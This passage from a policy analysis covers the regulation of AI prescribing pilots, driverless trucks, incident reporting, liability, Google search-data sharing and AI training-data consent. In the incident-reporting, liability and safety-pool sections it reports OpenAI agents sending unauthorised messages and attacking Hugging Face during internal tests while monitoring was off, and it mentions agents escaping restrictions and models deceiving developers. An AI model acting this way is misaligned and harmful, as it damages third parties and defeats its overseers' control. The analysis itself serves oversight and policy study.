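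Published accounts differ on how prescriptions will be reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology describes weekly reviews of a sample in the last stage. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that a physician will review 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval.

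The 0.6% figure is slightly too low, because it includes 100 patients whose physicians could stop a bad prescription. If only the next 400 receive prescriptions without prior approval, a clean record among them would still be consistent with a rate of up to 0.75%. The agreement target is looser still, because if physicians disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for a blood thinner.

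In the last stage, serious errors could take a long time to show up in the sample. If one prescription in 1,000 contains a serious error and physicians read a tenth of all prescriptions, Nolla would have to issue 10,000 for the sample to contain one such error on average. Patients will report many side effects, so the sample matters most for errors they don't notice, such as a treatment that does nothing.

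An earlier Utah pilot gives some evidence of what a permit can achieve. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the AI's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases before the launch. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The two percentages may not be directly comparable. The AI referred 28 of every 100 requests to a physician, and physicians considered about 9 of those 28 referrals overcautious.

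The permit also kept people in charge at first, and about three months after the launch a practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident by then, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients. Doctronic can prescribe autonomously in a class of drugs only after a physician has checked its first 250 renewals in that class, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if the physician found no errors in those 250, the true error rate could still be 1.2%.

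Regulators can also disagree among themselves. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot. The board, which had learned of the agreement only after the state made it, asked for a suspension. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, but the state involved board members in designing Nolla's pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

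Nolla charges $4.99 a month, so 500 patients would bring in about $2,500 a month. The company stands to gain mainly evidence and permission to expand. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Each of these would widen the operating domain, and a good record with adult acne would be weak evidence about any of them. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the original level of scrutiny. The pressure to expand is already strong, since the State of Utah asked in a presentation for help evaluating about 40 more pilot proposals.

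A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's product may also be a medical device that needs federal review.

### Three ways to license a truck

Governments apply quite different tests to driverless trucks:

| | California | Texas | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Department of Motor Vehicles | Department of Motor Vehicles | Transport ministry |
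| What the company must show | A safety case, and 500,000 test miles at each stage for heavy trucks | Its own statement that the truck obeys traffic law, records data and can stop safely if the system fails | That the vehicle drives safely and legally without human monitoring |
| When the rules apply | From 2026 for heavy trucks | From May 2026 | Fully from late 2027, as planned |
| What can happen later | Limits, suspension or loss of the permit | Limits, suspension or loss of the authorisation | Fines, limits, suspension or loss of the authorisation |

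California used to bar autonomous vehicles that weighed more than 10,000 pounds. Under its new rules, a developer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before commercial use. Each stage of testing requires 500,000 miles, which is more than Aurora's trucks had driven without a driver by June 2026. This requirement delays small companies most. A fleet of 200 trucks that each drive 4,000 miles a week would cover the distance in under a week, while a newcomer with five such trucks would need about six months for each stage.

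The 500,000-mile test also can't show much about deaths. If a truck completes it without a fatal crash, its rate of fatal crashes could still be 600 per 100 million miles. Average US drivers would have between one and two police-reported crashes over that distance, so the test can detect a truck that crashes many times as often as they do, but not one that crashes twice as often. That makes the safety case the more important part of the application, if the department has the expertise to challenge it.

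Texas relies mostly on what a company says about its own trucks and intervenes if they prove dangerous. This lets a developer start earning money and collecting driverless miles sooner, but other road users bear more of the early risk. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. There are no mileage figures for careful and competent drivers, so the ministry will have to rely on simulation and judgment to decide whether a vehicle meets the standard.

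Suspending a robotaxi company's permits can stop its driverless miles and fares at once, which a fine would not do. This happened to Cruise after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit the pedestrian, then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying among other things that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless operation across the country, and its owner, General Motors, ended the robotaxi programme in December 2024. The suspension contributed to that decision, as did the cost of running the service.

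### Reporting crashes and AI incidents

A reporting rule leaves the company free to operate but lets outsiders see some of what went wrong. Since 2021, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving or level 2 driver assistance. In June 2025 it relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist, or sets off an airbag. For driverless systems, companies must also send monthly reports of smaller crashes that cause more than $1,000 of damage.

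The order covers level 2 systems that were active at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash. Without this rule, a company could leave out a crash because the software had handed control to the driver a second earlier.

Teoh and colleagues used these reports to check Waymo's record, and journalists used them to count Tesla's robotaxi crashes. But the order doesn't require companies to publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for most fleets. Companies can also withhold parts of their crash descriptions as confidential. The reports would be far more useful if each company also published its monthly driverless miles.

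The penalties are small compared with the cost of developing a driverless vehicle. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for reports that omitted the dragging, which was less than its parent had been spending on it every day. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, and inaccurate reporting had contributed to that loss. A reporting duty therefore works best when another regulator can act on what the reports contain or omit.

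For developers of the largest AI models, comparable duties are much newer:

| Law | In force | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 1, 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |

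(The EU has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but has postponed its main duties for them to December 2027 and August 2028.)

How much must be reported under these laws depends on how they define an incident. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have injured anyone. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack meets that test. Many of the smaller cases that OpenAI published, such as an invented source, clearly do not.

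The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident, which can be months after it happens. OpenAI did not learn of three of its June incidents until August or September. Even if California's law had covered such incidents, a company that discovered one on August 31 could have waited until mid-September to report it, more than ten weeks after it happened. Requiring companies to monitor their agents would shorten that delay more than a tighter deadline would.

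It is too early to tell whether these laws make developers more careful. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. The most informative disclosures so far have come from OpenAI's voluntary reports and METR's investigation.

### Who pays when the supervisor leaves

Liability affects the loop by changing the costs involved. A company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to wait for better evidence, even if no regulator requires it.

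When a person supervises the car, courts can divide responsibility for a crash between that person and the company, but a company that removes the driver can no longer argue that the driver should have been watching. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a Tesla owner 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The owner was using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, and had looked away to find a dropped phone. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

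Contracts can pass part of the cost to someone else. Aurora plans to carry the insurance when it provides the whole haulage service, but carriers that buy only its driving system will probably insure their own trucks. An injured person could still sue Aurora over a defect in the system, and the carrier's insurer could try to recover its payment from Aurora. Under British law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim against whoever was at fault. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt rules that treat software as a product, so that people harmed by defective software can claim from its maker without proving negligence.

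The incentive could be strong. If each fatal crash cost the developer $10 million, crashes at the assumed human rate of 1.6 per 100 million miles would cost 16 cents a mile. For a truck ten times as dangerous, they would cost $1.60 a mile, almost twice the 85 cents that Aurora wants to charge for the driving system, so nobody could run such a truck at a profit over many millions of miles.

Damages might come too late, though. Even that truck would have a 93% chance of driving 440,000 miles without a fatal crash. A start-up with little more than a year of cash might expand because of this record and go bankrupt before the victims could collect. Compulsory insurance helps because the company has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong. But the federal minimum for trucks that carry ordinary freight is only $750,000, and an insurer has to base the premium on the same few miles of driving.

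Strict liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. They also found that concern about harm led an industry to develop technology that reduced the risk. Liability can therefore change the direction of innovation as well as its speed, though neither finding comes from AI or driverless vehicles.

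A California lawsuit is testing how far a developer's responsibility extends. The state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to OpenAI's and METR's accounts, some OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised activity by agents weeks before the attack, and the company had not run its monitoring software on these tests. Both facts may help the state, but it still has to prove its case, and a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many at the time.

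The agents caused the harm during internal tests, so a permit for selling a product would not have prevented it. Hugging Face was also not a customer that had accepted OpenAI's terms in exchange for a service. If the state wins the suit, developers will have a financial reason to contain and monitor a model long before they release it.

### Waivers that speed up the loop

Some safety rules assume that a vehicle has a driver, so a company may need an exemption even if its software drives well. NHTSA can exempt vehicles that don't meet a federal design standard, such as one written for cars with pedals. Federal law has long limited these exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. If each vehicle drove 50,000 miles a year, 2,500 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in just over two years. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this many miles without a death would be enough to show a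 death rate no higher than the human one. The limit therefore allows a serious test while keeping an unproven design out of millions of cars.

When a truck stops on a highway, federal rules require the driver to put out reflective triangles or similar warning devices within ten minutes, which a driverless truck can't do. In early 2023, Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking companies, to let them use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The agency refused in late 2024 because it did not think they had shown the beacons would be as safe. Aurora took the agency to court, and in October 2025 the agency granted a renewable three-month waiver.

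Without the waiver, Aurora might have needed crews stationed along its routes. At 65 miles an hour, a crew can travel about 11 miles in ten minutes, so it could cover about 22 miles of highway, 11 in either direction. The 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would need about 11 crews, day and night, however few trucks were running. The roughly 600-mile route to El Paso would need about 27. The cost per truck would be highest for small fleets whose operators are still learning. Removing that cost speeds up the loop without giving the driving software a new task, so the rule behind it looks like a better candidate for a waiver than a rule about brakes or sensors.

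The beacons still need to be tested separately, because a driver who misunderstands them could hit the stopped truck. Testing them only through driverless operation would be slow. If a truck has to stop on the roadside once every 10,000 miles, Aurora's 440,000 miles would have included 44 stops. Even if none of those stops led to a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 7% per stop. The companies could learn much faster by fitting beacons to ordinary trucks, whose drivers could still put out the warning triangles, and by measuring on a closed road how soon approaching drivers slow down or change lanes.

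## Data sharing and consent

Permits and liability affect what a company may do with its product. Governments can also make a company share the data it gets from its users, or limit what it may learn from them. Google's search logs are the main test of forced sharing, and both the EU and the US have ordered Google to share part of them with rivals.

### The European order

Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest online platforms, requires Google to give other search engines anonymised search data on fair terms. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing trade publication, Google set up a licensing programme in March 2024, but the programme attracted one customer, which took only a small sample. The data were four and a half months old on average, and a full quarterly set cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

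The privacy filter deterred buyers even more. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the past 13 months. This removed 90 to 100% of distinct queries, including nearly all the rare ones, for which the small search engine Cliqz had produced its weakest results.

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission replaced Google's method with its own. Under the new rules, Google must share users' queries, the results it showed them, the position of each result, and what users clicked, hovered over or scrolled past. The data include AI Overviews and the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission left the Gemini chatbot for later talks.

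Before sharing a query, Google has to remove account names, IP addresses and exact times. It then splits the query into pieces, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and single words. The query passes if more than 50 signed-in users have used each piece in the past 13 months and the query is not unusually long. Only one person may ever have searched for "bus from dundrum to red cow", so Google's old filter would drop it. The new filter keeps it if each word is common enough. The 50-user test removes only 10 to 20% of distinct queries.

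Google must also check that at least 1,000 users share the same location, language and device type on the day of the search. If fewer do, it gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it drops the record.

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* requires applicants to have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of service there or, for a newer company, more than €50 million in investment. AI chatbots that search the web qualify. They can use the data to find better pages for their answers, but not to train general-purpose models. Every recipient must pass an independent audit before it gets the data and regularly afterwards.

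Google may charge the cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return on the capital involved. It can sometimes add a margin for very large recipients. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value, but its own estimates of that value varied widely, with the highest over $20 billion. Sharing has to start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

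### The American order

The US District Court for the District of Columbia explained that its September 2025 order is meant to remove part of the data advantage Google gained through its illegal contracts.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What Google shares | Queries, results shown, their positions, clicks and other reactions | Part of its index, and clicks and other user data |
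| What Google keeps | Its algorithms and the addresses behind ads | Its ranking signals and advertising data |
| Who can apply | Search engines and chatbots that pass tests of size, record and security | "Qualified Competitors", which must requalify every year |
| Price | Cost of sharing plus a limited return | Marginal cost |
| Duration | Up to five years per recipient | Six years |

Ranking signals are scores that Google calculates to decide the order of results. A rival therefore gets some of the raw data but has to build its own ranking system. To qualify in the US, a company needs good data security, must not threaten national security, and must show that it plans to invest and compete. Chatbot companies can also qualify in the US. The court expects Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify each year without trouble.

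Progress has been slow. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeals, because data sharing was still months away and nobody could yet point to concrete harm from it. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were still negotiating legal protection for the staff of the committee that will oversee the remedy. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has since objected that the enforcers' proposals go beyond the order. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

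Google is also fighting the European order. On 29 September it asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order, arguing that it risks serious harm to users' privacy, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

Even with all of Google's click data, Bing's results would probably improve only slightly, but smaller search engines have more to gain because they receive far fewer rare queries.

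### Privacy and copying

Removing names from search logs does not always hide who made the searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL published searches under code numbers instead of names, and people could identify one user from her searches about her town, her surname and her health. The EU order makes identification harder by breaking up search histories so that a recipient sees at most three related queries from the same person together.

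Google told journalists that its security team had linked queries in the Commission's draft dataset to named people in less than two hours. According to PPC Land, the Commission replied that Google had picked extreme cases and had not shown that anyone could identify people at scale. The Commission also raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 after the draft. In its own tests, the chance of correctly linking one person's queries on a similar topic was as low as 10% in a group of 1,000 queries. The risk was greater for nearly identical queries, with a reported success rate of 20% in groups of 5,000, which the Commission later corrected to about 50%.

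These results suggest that a recipient would struggle to rebuild many people's search histories, but could sometimes link a few queries. The Commission relies on contracts and audits to prevent this. A contract can deter a company with a reputation to protect, but not someone who steals the file.

Google also argues that rivals could copy its results and profit from its investment. The order bans recipients from serving answers straight from the dataset, delays the data by at least a week and ends each recipient's access after five years. Such limits may also benefit the recipients, since a Chinese company improved its own search suggestions after it stopped borrowing the market leader's.

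*Rolling with the Punches*, a legal analysis published by Wolters Kluwer in April 2026, raises a different worry about the draft. Sharing data with AI chatbots could help them pull further ahead of traditional search engines, so a measure meant to open the market might replace one dominant company with another.

The effect of mandatory data sharing on investment depends on what the data cost to collect. Google gets clicks as a by-product of a very profitable service, and would keep collecting them even if it had to share them. Aurora's investors have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a few hundred thousand driverless miles. If Aurora had to hand over its driving records for the cost of copying them, investors would have much less reason to fund more driving.

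### How sharing can hurt customers

Hagiu and Wright argue that forcing firms to share data can leave customers worse off, because firms no longer need to win customers in order to learn from them. Take an example with two periods and no running costs, where the leader's product is worth 28 to customers and the newcomer's is worth 20. Serving customers in the first period would raise the value of the leader's product to 30. The newcomer learns faster, so serving them would raise the value of its product to 40.

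Without sharing, a newcomer that wins the first period can earn 12 in the second, the difference between 40 and 28. It is therefore willing to lose up to 12 in the first period, which makes its offer worth 32 to customers. The leader matches that offer because keeping the market will earn it 10 in the second period. Customers gain 32 in the first period and 20 in the second, or 52 in total.

If the firms share data, both learn no matter which one wins, so neither has a reason to sell at a loss. Customers gain only 20 in the first period. In the second period, the newcomer's product is worth 40 and the leader's is worth 30, and customers gain 30 from competition. Their total gain falls to 50, even though they end up with a much better product.

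The result can easily be the opposite. If the newcomer could reach only 30, sharing would raise the customers' total from 42 to 50. Forced sharing helps customers most where the newcomer was too weak to make the leader compete for them, which is truer of search than of coding assistants.

### What users allow companies to learn

Companies that sell AI assistants set their own rules on learning from users, within the limits of privacy law. These rules differ mainly between personal and business accounts:

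| | Personal accounts | How long the company keeps data | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (since autumn 2025) | Users choose, with the switch initially set to allow training | Five years with training allowed, otherwise 30 days | No training by default |
| OpenAI | Training unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes a chat, then usually up to 30 days | No training by default |
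| GitHub Copilot (since April 2026) | Training unless the user switches it off | Varies by type of data and where people use Copilot | No training |
| Cursor (before SpaceX bought it) | Training unless Privacy Mode is on | With Privacy Mode on, outside model providers keep no code | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

A user who has switched training off may still send Anthropic a whole conversation by rating an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If its safety systems flag that user's conversations, Anthropic can also use them to train software that detects misuse.

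The default setting has a large effect on how much data a company gets, because most people never change it. Suppose 20% of users would switch training off if it were on by default, but only 10% would switch it on if it were off. The company would learn from 80% of users with training on by default and 10% with it off, an eightfold difference. If a model improved with data as Bing's results do, each halving of the data would lower its quality by the same small amount, so an eightfold reduction would lower it by three times that amount. A large company could probably tolerate that, but a start-up with few users might have too little data left to learn anything useful.

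Excluding businesses changes the mix of data, which can matter more than volume. Suppose an assistant handles 600 coding tasks for individuals, 10 of which involve large, old codebases, and 400 for companies, 100 of which do. If the developer trains only on the individuals' tasks, the share involving such codebases falls from 11% to under 2%. More individual users would add examples but hardly change that share. The developer could instead pay a few companies for their records or build simulated versions of the work.

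People who refuse to share their data are unlikely to be typical users. Someone who discusses an illness or a legal dispute has more reason to opt out of training than someone who asks for a recipe, so the model may be trained on fewer of the conversations in which mistakes do the most harm.

Limits on how long a company can keep data have little effect on fast training. Cursor's Composer learned from users in cycles of about five hours, so a 30-day limit would hardly have slowed it. But the same limit could prevent a company from learning from a security flaw found after 90 days, because the record of how the agent wrote the code would be gone. Keeping data longer helps with faults that take time to appear, but a break-in would then expose more of it.

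When a customer agrees to share camera footage from a self-driving vehicle, the footage can include pedestrians who have no way to consent, and no account setting can solve this.

### Sharing failures, as airlines do

A rule for sharing safety data would cover crashes, near misses and incidents with AI agents. Aviation has run a similar system for half a century. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA jet made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

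The US set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and analysts remove names before publishing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this does not cover accidents or crimes.

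Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but not how often it occurs. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled data from their flight recorders in a programme run by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation. MITRE can calculate hazard rates because the data include uneventful flights. Each airline can compare itself with the industry average without seeing a competitor's records.

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, when airlines and the FAA were using shared data to choose safety measures. Better aircraft and warning equipment also contributed. The system can fail when nobody acts on the data in time, as happened before an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 earlier cases in which helicopters and airliners had come too close there.

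Carmakers have a smaller equivalent, the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which they pool data on driver-assistance features with the federal road safety regulator. MITRE again holds the records. A 2025 study found that automatic emergency braking prevented 46% of rear-end crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. No comparable pool covers the near misses and mileage of all driverless fleets.

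AI developers share less data than airlines do. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. The public AI Incident Database collects cases mostly from news reports. Neither provides counts of both failures and normal operations, which airlines get from MITRE.

### What a safety pool would need

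Pooling data helps most with rare hazards. Suppose a dangerous situation arises on average once every 50 million miles, and ten companies drive 10 million miles each. Each company has an 18% chance of encountering it, but the chance that at least one will is 86%. If that company shares the record, the other nine can test their trucks on the same situation in simulation. The pooled miles would not show that all ten companies' trucks are safe, since each company's software may fail in different ways.

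For trucks, a useful record would include the sensor data around the event, the software version, the weather and road, and the fleet's total miles in similar conditions. For agents, it would include the model, its permissions, the actions it took, how someone discovered the problem, and how many similar tasks ended normally. Companies should also record near misses, such as a deletion that a monitor blocked. Compulsory reports mostly cover serious harm, so companies would need some protection to volunteer these smaller failures. As in aviation, that protection should not cover a company that hides an accident or deliberately breaks the law.

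Such a pool could have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had promptly reported the unauthorised messages that its staff noticed in late May, other developers could have checked whether their own isolated agents could do the same. Writing the report might also have led OpenAI's staff to examine the messages more closely.

The search orders would not produce this kind of knowledge. A click log helps a rival find pages that people like, but it contains little information about which answers misled them. Similarly, shared records of one company's successful coding sessions would help a weaker company train a more capable agent, but the lessons from the first company's failures would stay in its internal reports. The second company could then reach the same level of autonomy faster than the first did, and repeat the first company's accidents.

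Sharing safety records can also spread capability. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence on faster AI research because it could have helped competitors, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped its restrictions could help an attacker. A pool could limit access and allow companies to use its records only for safety tests, much as the EU order limits search data to improving search. The limit on use would be hard to enforce, because a clip of a truck braking late for a torn tyre can serve as both a test and a training example.
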